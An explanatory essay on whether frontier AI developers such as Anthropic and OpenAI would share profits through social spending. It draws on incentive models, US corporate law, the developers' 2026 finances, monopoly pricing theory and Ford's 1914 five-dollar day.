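# Whether Frontier AI Developers Would Share Their Profits Through Social Spending

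## Why a company would give profits away: the incentives and the law

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. People who run companies like these often say that everyone should share in the gains. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who would call it a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of West Coast companies, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wants the benefits to reach as many people as possible. Neither man named a sum. Whether AI companies would really give up profits for people outside the firm, and what could make them do it, depends partly on incentives and partly on company law, and both issues long predate AI.

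Automation is the reason people ask whether AI developers would share their profits. A labour-saving technology produces the same output with fewer hours of human work, and the wages it saves go to someone other than the workers. Suppose an insurer pays its claims clerks $10 million a year, then replaces them with an AI service that does the same work for $3 million. The clerks lose $10 million in wages. The insurer has $7 million to keep or pass on to its customers, and the AI developer receives $3 million, from which it must pay for computers and staff, so it may not make a profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) argues that automation raises the return on capital and that relatively few people own much capital, so income could move from workers to shareholders. It treats mass joblessness as possible and worth planning for, but does not predict it, and notes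 that people have wrongly predicted it many times before.

A company's gains can reach customers as lower prices, staff as wages and bonuses, governments as taxes, and shareholders as dividends or share buybacks. The company can also give away money, its own shares or other assets. The term social spending covers only these gifts, when they are made for purposes outside the firm, whether they go to displaced workers, charities, a public fund or people at large. Lower prices, higher wages and taxes may do the public more good than any gift, but a firm offers the first two in order to sell and to hire, and it has no choice about paying taxes. Some cases are less clear. Severance pay beyond what a contract requires looks like social spending, while a founder who gives away her own shares is not spending the company's money.

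### Six incentives

The most direct reason for a company to give profits away is its workers' bargaining power. Employees who can stop production can threaten to strike over new machines unless the owners compensate them, for example through a fund for displaced workers. This incentive is probably weak for an AI developer, because most of the people its products displace work for someone else. Insurance clerks whose jobs are being automated, for example, can strike against the insurer that employs them, but they have no labour to withhold from the company that trained the model.

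Pre-emption means giving voluntarily to make a tax, a law or a seizure less likely. O'Keefe and colleagues offer a version of this idea when they argue that spreading the gains from AI automatically would lower the risk of popular pressure for drastic measures. Here the company has to satisfy voters and officials, who need not work for it or buy anything from it.

A third incentive is recruiting and keeping staff, since skilled people may prefer an employer whose purposes they approve of, or accept lower pay to work there. A fourth is reputation, since customers, neighbours and business partners may treat a generous firm better. This overlaps with pre-emption, because customers also vote, but a firm can want goodwill even when no new law is likely.

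The other two incentives need not bring the company any return. The people who control it may want the money to go to others. Or the company may have made a binding promise earlier, in a contract or in its charter, or by giving shares to a foundation that will not give them back, though someone must have had a reason to make that promise.

### A simple model of giving

A few symbols help to keep these incentives apart. Let a firm with a given profit choose a gift *g* so as to make the following sum as large as possible:

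(profit − *g*) + *B*(*g*) + *wS*(*g*)

*B* is the private return to giving, meaning whatever the company itself gains from the gift: a strike avoided, a tax averted, staff kept, goodwill won. *S* is the gift's value to society in money terms. The weight *w* measures how much the firm's controllers care about that value compared with a dollar in the company's accounts, so that *w* = 0 describes people who do not care at all and *w* = 1 describes people who care about a stranger's dollar as much as the firm's own. If each further dollar brings a smaller return than the one before, the firm goes on giving until

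*B*′(*g*) + *wS*′(*g*) = 1,

where the primes stand for the return on the next dollar. Say that the next dollar brings the company 70 cents in goodwill and does $1.50 of good in the world, and that the controllers put a weight of 0.2 on that good. Then 0.70 + 0.2 × 1.50 = 1, and the firm stops there. If even the first dollar brings less than a dollar by this reckoning, the firm gives nothing.

Bargaining power, pre-emption, recruitment and reputation all affect giving through *B*, and the controllers' personal wishes affect it through *w*. A binding promise instead sets a minimum for *g*, whatever the controllers would now prefer.

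The model also shows that pre-emption has a free-rider problem. Each company gains when others pay to calm the public, so each has reason to let the others pay. In a hypothetical industry of five equal firms, there is a 30% chance that the legislature will impose a one-off levy of $20 billion on the industry. A gift of $1 billion to displaced workers would calm the public enough to cut that chance to 20%. This would lower the industry's expected levy by $2 billion, twice the cost of the gift. But each firm would pay only a fifth of the levy, so a firm that made the gift alone would spend $1 billion to lower its own expected levy by $0.4 billion, while its four rivals would gain $1.6 billion between them for nothing. No firm gives, even though the industry as a whole would benefit.

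In theory, the firms could split the cost, with each contributing $0.2 billion and making a net gain of $0.2 billion. But if the calming effect is proportional to the money given, any firm that dropped out would save its $0.2 billion and lose only $0.08 billion in added risk. The arrangement therefore needs something to keep firms in it, such as a contract among them or a government that deals with each one individually. Concentration would also help, because a firm that expected to pay more than half the levy would gain more than $1 billion from the gift and would make it alone.

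In this example, the gift lowers the amount the public can expect to receive. Without the gift, the public can expect 30% of $20 billion, or $6 billion. With it, the public gets $1 billion for certain and can expect 20% of $20 billion, or $4 billion, for a total of $5 billion. The public loses the same $1 billion that the industry gains on balance. The gift could still be the better outcome if a levy did damage of its own or the legislature wasted the proceeds. But pre-emption can succeed and still reduce total social spending, and controllers who cared about the public and expected the state to spend the levy well would have reason not to make the gift.

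### The commitment problem

A promise made before profits arrive may no longer suit the company once they do. A young company with a 1% chance of one day making a $100 billion profit might promise to give away $20 billion if that happens. The expected cost today is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. If the promise attracts engineers and goodwill worth $300 million, making it is good business even for people with no charitable motives. But if the profit comes, the company will already have received those benefits. Keeping the promise will then cost $20 billion, and the only remaining private benefit will be avoiding whatever harm the company would suffer from breaking it.

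Even founders who are sincere at the start may change their minds, sell, or lose control to people with a lower *w*. The promise's reliability therefore depends on whether somebody outside the company can enforce it and would have a reason to, or whether the company has already parted with the asset. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues want AI firms to bind themselves before any of them has a serious prospect of enormous profits. The engineers in the example should want the same if they took the job because of the promise.

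### What American company law allows

The law does not force companies to make as much money as possible for shareholders, though many people believe it does. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of people who manage property on behalf of others. *The Delaware Way*, a guide from the state of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, divides this duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty requires directors to seek in good faith what is best for the corporation and its stockholders, within the law and without regard to their own interests. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide.

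Judges, though, enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors have met them. If most of the board has no conflicting interest, and the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, the court will not second-guess their decision even when it turns out badly. In a speech, *Back to Basics* (Will, 2026), the Delaware judge Lori Will defended the rule on the ground that judges are not business people and that directors would stop taking risks if they feared a lawsuit over every failure. She was strict, however, about whom a company is for, saying that the interests of employees or the community "can be a means, but not an end". She argued that a board that could justify any decision by pointing to one group or another would be accountable to nobody.

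The leading case on corporate gifts is *A. P. Smith Mfg. Co. v. Barlow* (1953). In 1951 the directors of A. P. Smith, a New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants with about 300 employees, voted to give $1,500 to Princeton University. Some stockholders objected, and the company went to court to establish that it could make the gift. Under the older common-law rule, which courts had applied in *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) and other cases, managers could spend company money on a good cause only if the company benefited. A. P. Smith's president testified that the gift was a sound investment that would earn goodwill and help secure trained staff. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the gift. The judges observed that control of wealth had passed largely from individuals to large corporations, and that the public had come to expect corporations to give.

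The court kept the requirement that a gift benefit the company but interpreted it very broadly. Werbelow (1954), in *Corporations-Ultra Vires Acts-Gifts to Educational Institutions*, noted that contributing to the survival of free enterprise now seemed to be enough of a benefit, and thought this made the old limit "no limitation at all". He also thought the judges could have based the decision on a New Jersey statute alone. The statute authorised charitable gifts, but let holders of a quarter of the stock block further gifts once a company had given 1% of its capital and surplus.

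The Delaware Code also gives every corporation the power to make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". According to LexPlug's case brief of *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*, a 1969 dispute over a gift of stock worth about $528,000, the amount must be reasonable, and the limits on tax deductions for gifts are a helpful guide to what is reasonable. An ordinary programme of corporate charity easily passes this test, but it is much less certain that giving away half of an enormous profit would. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts judge a decision by its prospects when the directors made it, so a pledge made early, when its expected cost is low, should be lawful however much the company eventually pays. They admit that such a pledge is "somewhat unprecedented".

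Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have become public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The public's interests therefore count in their own right, and a board that gives heavily no longer has to argue that stockholders will eventually get the money back.

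The statute requires directors to balance competing interests, but it does not require them to give any particular amount, or anything at all. A director meets the duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The intended beneficiaries have no rights under the statute because, under the Delaware Code, directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. The company must report on its progress to its stockholders at least every two years, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

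Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion. A displaced clerk could not sue, and a gift would reduce the dividends of most stockholders who could. One exception is a charity or foundation that owns a large block of shares.

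### Friedman and his critics

The law leaves directors a good deal of room to give, but there is an older argument about whether they should. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) that they should not. He reasoned that an executive is an employee of the owners, and that one who spends more on a social cause than serves the company is spending money that belongs to stockholders, customers or staff, all of whom could have given it away themselves. Such an executive is "in effect imposing taxes" and deciding how to spend them, though nobody elected him to do either. Friedman added that skill at running a company does not make an executive an expert on poverty or inflation, and that stockholders may well fire him for this spending.

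Friedman's objection to corporate giving was narrower than people tend to remember. He accepted that owners may give away their own money. He also accepted that a large employer in a small town may gain by paying for local amenities, because it will find good staff more easily or lose less to theft, and that a tax deduction can let stockholders give more through the company than on their own. In the terms of the model, he was content for the executives of a public company to pursue *B* and wanted them to set *w* at zero. It annoyed him when companies presented such spending as social responsibility, which he called "hypocritical window dressing". Company law encourages the opposite misrepresentation, because a board that gives out of generosity is safer if it records that the gift will be good for business. A company's stated reason for a gift is therefore poor evidence of why it gave.

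Friedman's assumption about what owners want is the part that Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reject. Shareholders are ordinary people who care about money and about other things as well. Someone who would spend $100 of her own to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably like a company she partly owns to do the same. Their model gives a company two courses of action, a "dirty" one that earns more and does damage to outsiders, and a "clean" one that earns less and does none. A shareholder who puts a weight λ on the damage (it plays much the same part as *w*) votes for the clean course if

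λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage.

Suppose a company can earn $100 million in a way that does $80 million of damage, or $70 million in a way that does none. The clean option gives up $30 million of profit to prevent $80 million of damage, so a shareholder who counts a stranger's loss of a dollar as a loss of 38 cents or more (30/80) would vote for it. Shareholders could not get the same result by taking the extra $30 million as a dividend and trying to repair the damage themselves. The company has to make the choice because the profit can't be separated from the harm.

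On charity, however, Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman. When a company gives away $30 million to do $30 million of good, the ratio is 1, and since no λ in their model exceeds 1, no shareholder votes in favour. The shareholders could have taken the money as a dividend and made the gift themselves. This weakens the case for expecting socially minded investors to push AI developers into large cash gifts. The argument applies less strongly to choices that only the company can make, such as how quickly to sell a product that replaces workers, or whether to bind its future profits now.

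They also assume in their model that people weigh the social good only in decisions for which they feel responsible, so an investor who would vote for a company to take the clean course will still buy shares in a dirty one if others made the decision to pollute. On this view, the people who buy a generous founder's shares will not continue her generosity unless somebody asks them to vote. However, *The New Corporate Governance*, by Hart and Zingales, describes a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may reduce market value.

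*Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, gives three accounts of why companies behave responsibly. In the first, the company takes a longer view of its own profits, and what looks like sacrifice pays off later. In the second, which the paper calls delegated philanthropy, investors, customers or employees accept a lower return, a higher price or a smaller wage because they want the company to do good on their behalf, which is easier than each doing it separately. In the third, insiders initiate the philanthropy, with managers or directors spending the company's money on causes they like themselves. Friedman's complaint about taxation applies squarely to the third account, hardly at all to the first, and to the second only so far as the company has misread what these groups want.

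The three accounts imply different responses when circumstances change. A company that gives to protect its long-run profits should give more when it faces a strike or a levy, and less once the threat has passed. Delegated philanthropy should last as long as investors, customers or staff knowingly keep paying for it. Giving that depends on the insiders' own wishes may continue for years while conditions are calm, then end soon after someone else takes control.

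## Whether there are profits to share, and sharing through lower prices

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers best known for promising to share their profits, have made little or no profit so far. Their revenue is growing fast, though, and investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. Customers may gain far more from cheap AI than anyone will ever receive from the developers as a gift.

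### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17.0 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Expenses rose faster than revenue, so an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

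Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes from the prospectus. It had rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and it had booked a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation matching it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's own adjusted margin leaves out that charge and the pay it gives staff in shares. On this measure it earned 15% of revenue, down from 19%. (The figures of $16.8 billion and 11% that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, relayed from Bloomberg a few days earlier were too low.)

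People disagree about whether this makes Anthropic profitable. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), called profit "still elusive" and cited a net loss of $104 billion over nine months. But $94 billion of that is an accounting charge that took no cash out of the company. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and as the shares rose in value, so did the amount it owed noteholders on paper. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because its business brings in more cash than it uses, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts its operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the nine months.

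Anthropic's spending commitments matter more than the accounting in determining whether there is cash to share. It has signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about half of this is due before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of the end of September. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate would total $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due in those twelve months. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

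Anthropic can pay these bills for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November. But this is mostly money that investors provided to help the company grow. The company has no near-term plans to pay its shareholders dividends, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026).

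OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is much further from having a profit to share. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, even though revenue rose by about half. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that relays the Wall Street Journal, puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in, compared with about $1.50 a quarter earlier. These losses exclude $2.6 billion of pay in shares. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years for computing power.

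### Why a company worth $1.5 trillion may have little to give

*Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over a company's whole life, and nearly all of Anthropic's profits are still to come.

Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, and expect a company to distribute nothing for five years and then pay out profits that grow by 4% a year forever. They could sensibly pay $1.5 trillion for it today if they expected a payout of about $145 billion in the sixth year. For comparison, Alphabet, the owner of Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. In a more detailed estimate, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion, depended on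 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of serving customers. If less than 35% were left, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less.

Investors who pay $83 a share have therefore already paid for the profits they hope to receive. The founders, staff and early investors have made the fortunes, because they got their shares for much less. If a company announces a large gift before it sells shares, buyers can pay less for them, and the earlier owners bear the cost. If it announces the gift afterwards, the buyers bear part of the cost and have good reason to object, so the commitment problem is worse for a developer that goes public before deciding whether to make such a gift.

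A developer without profits can still give away shares. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The next day Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that he would recommend "giving the shares directly to the public". He then pledged one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (Chapman, 2026) values the gift at $10.66 billion, based on the latest share price of $146.03 and about 73 million children. Musk called the gift "the first of many" but did not explain how he would carry it out.

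*Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the shares would be Musk's own. If so, SpaceX would give up nothing, and its other shareholders' portion of the company would not shrink, as it would if SpaceX issued new shares. The pledge is therefore personal philanthropy. It is also a weak commitment, because American courts do not generally enforce a bare promise to make a gift. Each child would receive little. A child who sold the share at once would have about $146, and SpaceX would have to do extremely well before a share that a child kept could replace much of a parent's lost wages.

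### Companies that already make large profits

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are already profitable. According to their annual reports for 2024 (Microsoft's year ended in June), their operations generated about $335 billion in cash in total. They spent $134 billion of it on property and equipment, much of it data centres. They paid another $144 billion to shareholders, $34 billion as dividends and $110 billion through buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares, leaving the remaining shareholders with a larger portion of the company. All three have since sharply increased their spending on data centres.

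Their gifts are small compared with these sums. In July 2025 Microsoft announced it would give schools, colleges and charities more than $4 billion over five years, partly as its own technology. That is about $0.8 billion a year, or 2% of the $39 billion it paid to shareholders in its 2024 financial year. American law would have let the directors give much more. So there is little reason to expect that Anthropic or OpenAI would start giving large sums just because they became profitable.

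### How competition passes gains to customers

Customers can gain from AI even if developers don't want to share their profits. In the earlier example, an insurer replaced $10 million of clerks' wages with a $3 million AI service. Suppose the service costs its developer $2 million to run. A rival with a similar model can offer it for $2.5 million and still make money. If enough rivals do the same, the price falls towards $2 million and the insurer keeps nearly all of the saving. Competition among insurers can then turn the saving into cheaper policies. If developers compete but insurers do not, the insurers' shareholders keep the gain.

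Some developers are already cutting prices. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Sacra describes aggressive price cuts by OpenAI and competition from Chinese rivals, which publish models that customers can run through other providers. A developer that cuts prices under this pressure is trying to keep its customers, so the cuts are little evidence of how generous it would be if the pressure eased.

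The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value that technological advances created in the American nonfarm economy between 1948 and 2001. The rest went mostly to consumers through lower prices. If the same held for an AI system that created $1 trillion of value, its developers would keep $22 billion. Giving away a tenth of that would add $2.2 billion to the $978 billion that other people had already received.

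It is unclear whether the estimate would hold for AI. Nordhaus averaged over thousands of innovations, many of them easy to copy, whereas a frontier model needs computing power that few companies can afford. Investors are betting that developers will keep a good deal of the value they create. At 2.2%, a single company would have to create about $6.6 trillion of value a year, roughly a fifth of US GDP, to earn the $145 billion in the example above. But rivals have so far matched each new model within months, and business customers often switch between suppliers. Even a few suppliers can keep prices low if they continue to compete.

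### What a socially minded monopolist would charge

A developer with no close rival could choose to charge less than it might. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, worked out what such a company should charge if it cared about more than profit. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) In their model one company controls an AI that does certain kinds of work exactly as well as people do. The company wants to make the following total as large as possible:

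profits + the welfare of households + λ × (wages of affected workers, relative to what they were before AI)

All three parts cover future years, with later years counting for less. The company may value a dollar more in a poor household than in a rich one, so μ is the average value it puts on a household's dollar compared with a dollar of profit, much like the weight *w* in the earlier model of giving. The weight λ (unrelated to Hart and Zingales's λ) measures how much the company dislikes disrupting jobs. It applies only to wage losses, with no allowance for goods that become cheaper. Lehr and Restrepo suggest that a company might think such losses unfair, or might want to reduce public discontent. In the second case, λ reflects the kind of private return to giving that drives pre-emption.

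The standard rule for a company that cares only about profit is

(*P* − *C*)/*P* = 1/ε,

where *P* is the price, *C* is the cost of supplying one more unit, known as marginal cost, and ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. If a 1% price rise loses 3% of sales, ε is 3, and a service that costs $2 million to run should sell for $3 million. The company in the model replaces the 1 with a number *M*:

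(*P* − *C*)/*P* = *M*/ε, with *M* = 1 − μ + μ*G* + λ*D*.

The 1 represents the profit motive. Subtracting μ lowers the price because the company values its customers' gains. *G* is positive if the workers who compete with the AI come mostly from households whose dollars the company values more than average, and negative if they come from richer ones. *D* measures how much the AI threatens wages as a proportion of what people used to earn, so losing the same number of dollars counts for more if the worker is low-paid. Both *G* and *D* shrink as the company sells more AI.

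If ε is 3 and the cost is $2 million, the price is $2 million when *M* is zero, $2.4 million when *M* is 0.5, and $3.33 million when *M* is 1.2.

Leaving the workers aside for now, the case for a low price can be seen in a cut from $3 million to $2.4 million. If demand keeps responding in the same way, the cut nearly doubles the number of customers. Divided by the original number of customers, the developer's total profit falls from $1 million to $0.78 million, while the customers' total gain is $0.84 million, almost four times what the developer gives up. Some of that gain goes to existing customers, who pay less, and some to new customers who could not afford the service before. A company that values customers' gains at even 50 cents on the dollar should make the cut.

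By contrast, a company that cares mainly about job stability has a reason to start with a high price. Since the AI's work is as good as a clerk's, nobody will pay a clerk more than the AI costs, so each price cut lowers clerks' wages. A high starting price limits the fall in wages while clerks find other occupations. As they leave, there are fewer clerks to protect, so the company has less reason to keep the price high.

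### The American estimates

Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to 525 occupations, using American census survey data from 2017 to 2021. For each occupation, they imagined an AI that does the work at half the cost of a person. They set the responsiveness of demand for each kind of work at 3, assumed that 4% of the affected workers move to other occupations each year, and used the American tax system to set the value of a dollar held by rich and poor households. They set μ and λ to 0.5 wherever a company had those aims, so that it would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy, or to raise the average displaced worker's wage by $2. They also calculated what a social planner would choose if it controlled the supply of AI and put no special weight on profit.

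| What the company or planner values | Markup over cost at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total gains | 15% | 20% |
| Profit and job stability | Above 32%, most of all for low-paid work | 50% |
| Profit, welfare and job stability | 33% for low-paid work, 15% for high-paid work | 20% |
| Planner: welfare and job stability | 7% for low-paid work, under 1% for high-paid work | 0% |

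The profit-seeking company starts with a markup of 32% because it still competes with the workers it is replacing, and raises the markup as they leave. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded monopolist should mostly refrain from using its market power, except perhaps in the first years. They also argue against a special tax on a monopolist's AI, because the monopolist already keeps the price high and the quantity low.

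Concern for the poor would change a company's prices only slightly. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers in the United States, but many live with someone who earns more, and on average they are at the 42nd percentile of household income. Many of the poorest households have no wages to lose. Even a company that put ten times as much weight on reducing inequality as is implicit in the American tax system would raise its markup on AI that replaces low-paid work by only about one percentage point.

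The advice changes when developers compete. When several equal developers each decide how much to supply, the profit motive in the formula is divided by the number of developers. If the cost is $2 million and there are no remaining workers to compete with, four profit-seeking developers would charge about $2.18 million under the same rule, while a monopolist would charge $3 million. Cutting prices further then brings only a small social gain, and protecting workers becomes the main reason for a socially minded developer to depart from the market price.

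### People who lose wages and buy little AI

The model is less informative about the workers themselves. A clerk who earned $40,000 a year might now compete with an AI that costs $20,000 a year to run. Her work would then be worth $26,400 a year at the profit-seeking company's launch price, $23,000 at the 15% markup, and $20,000 at cost. She loses at least a third of her pay in every case, and the more socially minded the price, the more she loses. If 4% of clerks leave the occupation each year, half of the original clerks are still in it after 17 years.

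In the model, cheaper goods make up for some of this. But Lehr and Restrepo's simplifying assumptions imply that every household buys the same amount of each good that AI makes cheaper, so the displaced clerk saves as many dollars as a rich customer. They also assume that the firms using AI compete fully and pass on their savings. In reality, a cut in AI prices first helps those who buy a lot of AI. Sacra reports that customers spending at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026. A clerk who uses a free chatbot gains from cheaper business software only if her insurer, bank or shop lowers its prices.

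The model also leaves out the cost of developing AI. Profit in the model is the price minus the running cost, multiplied by the amount sold, so a company that charges the running cost breaks even. A real developer that charged only the running cost would have no revenue left to train its next model, and investors would have to fund the training. Lehr and Restrepo also set aside catastrophic risks from AI, which might be a reason to sell it more slowly.

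In the model, the developer can set its price but cannot pay displaced workers directly. The more the government redistributes through taxes, the less the developer needs to worry about inequality when it sets its price, and the stronger the case for charging little. The choice is harder where the government redistributes little. In the example above, cutting the price from $3 million to $2.4 million costs the developer $0.22 million and brings customers $0.84 million, which is a good trade for society as a whole. But the clerks receive almost none of that $0.84 million unless they are customers, whereas the developer could have paid them the $0.22 million directly.

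## Ford's five-dollar day and company welfare programmes, 1914 to the 1930s

In January 1914, less than a year after installing its first moving assembly lines, the Ford Motor Company roughly doubled its workers' daily pay and called the increase a share of the profits. The five-dollar day made Henry Ford famous as a generous employer, but most of the money probably bought something he needed, and none of it went to people whose work the new methods had made unnecessary.

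### The assembly line and the men who left it

In 1910 about two-thirds of Ford's workers were foremen or skilled mechanics, who shaped parts from outside suppliers until they fit together. Over the next few years the company made a single car, the Model T, from parts so exact that they needed no fitting, and divided the work into small repeated tasks. It installed moving assembly lines in April 1913 and extended them to final chassis assembly in October, and most jobs now took minutes to learn.

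*Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) uses company archives, trade journals and earlier histories to reconstruct conditions at Ford. In 1913, 50,448 people left a workforce that averaged 13,623, a turnover rate of 370% in a city where 200% was common. Most never formally resigned. Of the roughly 7,300 who left in March, 71% had missed five days in a row without an excuse. On an average day a tenth of the workforce was absent, and more than 1,300 substitutes had to do tasks they did not know.

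In October 1913 Ford raised pay by 15%, simplified its pay scales and stopped foremen from firing people at will. Turnover fell that month but seems to have risen sharply again in November and December.

On January 5, 1914, Ford and his business manager, James Couzens, announced that the working day would fall from nine hours to eight and that minimum pay would rise from about $2.34 a day to $5. They expected this to cost $10 million in the first year, about half the forecast profit. By calling the extra money a profit share, the company could attach conditions to it and avoid promising to continue it if business worsened. It initially committed to only one year.

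The company excluded women from the profit share, as well as men under 22 unless they supported a family, and from that autumn it also required six months' service. A new Sociological Department sent 150 inspectors to workers' homes. A man could lose his share for heavy drinking, gambling, keeping an untidy house or failing to save, and could recover all of it only if he reformed within thirty days. The company's personnel manager reported that 69% of the workforce qualified within six months and 90% by mid-1916, though these figures apparently left out recent recruits. According to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, workers came to resent the inspections, and the department had largely disappeared by 1921.

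### What Ford got for the money

| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Annual turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Workers discharged | 8,490 | 926 | 27 |
| Price of a Model T | $600 | $550 | $490 |
| Company profit | $27.1 million | $31.8 million | $40.3 million |

These figures come from Raff and Summers, who also found that absenteeism fell from 10% on October 6, 1913 to 2.5% on the same day a year later. They estimated that output per worker rose 40% to 70% after January 1914, allowing for the seasons and the existing trend. The labour cost of each Model T chassis rose 43%, from $17.03 in December 1913 to $24.39 a year later, while pay roughly doubled.

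Higher pay doesn't explain all of this. A recession reached Detroit in 1914, and Raff estimated that it accounted for up to half of the fall in turnover. The company was also still reorganising production, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of the pay and the machinery.

Lower turnover covered only about 6% of the cost of Ford's raise. Raff and Summers put the cost of training a replacement at a week's pay, or $30. After they allowed for the recession, the share of the workforce leaving each day had fallen by 0.52 percentage points. Ford therefore saved 0.0052 × $30, or about 16 cents per worker per day, compared with a raise of $2.66. If the raise paid for itself, it did so mainly because people worked harder. William Klann, a production foreman, recalled that managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the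 lines".

### Why Ford paid

An efficiency wage is higher than a firm needs to offer to fill its jobs, but raises profits by making people work harder or stay in their jobs longer. Ford could certainly have filled its jobs for less. Men had been queuing at the gates for work before the announcement, and a week afterwards 12,000 gathered in freezing weather until the police turned a fire hose on them. Raff and Summers concluded that efficiency wages were the most plausible explanation, but they had doubts about the details. The jobs were simple and supervisors could easily see who was slacking, so Ford should have had little need for high pay to make men work hard. Two years later, in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, Raff (1988) judged several efficiency-wage theories implausible as an explanation.

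In *Dodge v. Ford*, the law professor Roe (2021) puts more weight on unions. The Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, had led a strike at the carmaker Studebaker in 1913 and was trying to organise Ford's workers. An associate remembered Ford saying that he would "lick" the union by paying $5 a day. The union was already in decline, though Ford could not have known that it would fail. The more moderate American Federation of Labor tried to organise the plant in 1914 and blamed its failure on the five-dollar day.

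Ford could afford to pay workers more to avoid labour unrest because it had almost no competition. The Model T had 96% of the market for cheap cars, and in 1912 the company's profits exceeded 132% of its tangible assets. Economists call profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business a rent, and Roe sees the five-dollar day as dividing Ford's rent between the owners and workers who could stop the assembly line.

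Ford's own beliefs may have mattered too. In *Did Henry Ford Mean to Pay Efficiency Wages?*, Taylor (2003) accepts that the results largely fit efficiency-wage theory but doubts that it describes Ford's motive. Roe notes that Taylor describes Ford as believing that high wages increase demand and so employment. A single company could not have recovered the cost of higher wages this way. Ford Motor Company earned about $122 per car in its 1914 financial year, so if all 14,000 workers had bought a new car every year, it would have earned $1.7 million on an outlay of $10 million. For the idea to work, other employers must raise wages too, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

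Ford's company most likely introduced the five-dollar day to get its workers to cooperate. It was very profitable and had become unusually vulnerable to absent, slow or rebellious workers. Generosity is hard to rule out as a motive, since Ford owned 58.5% of the company and could indulge himself. But he later denied that any charity was involved, and the other shareholders, some of whom were willing to sue him, raised no serious objection to the plan, probably because they expected it to be profitable.

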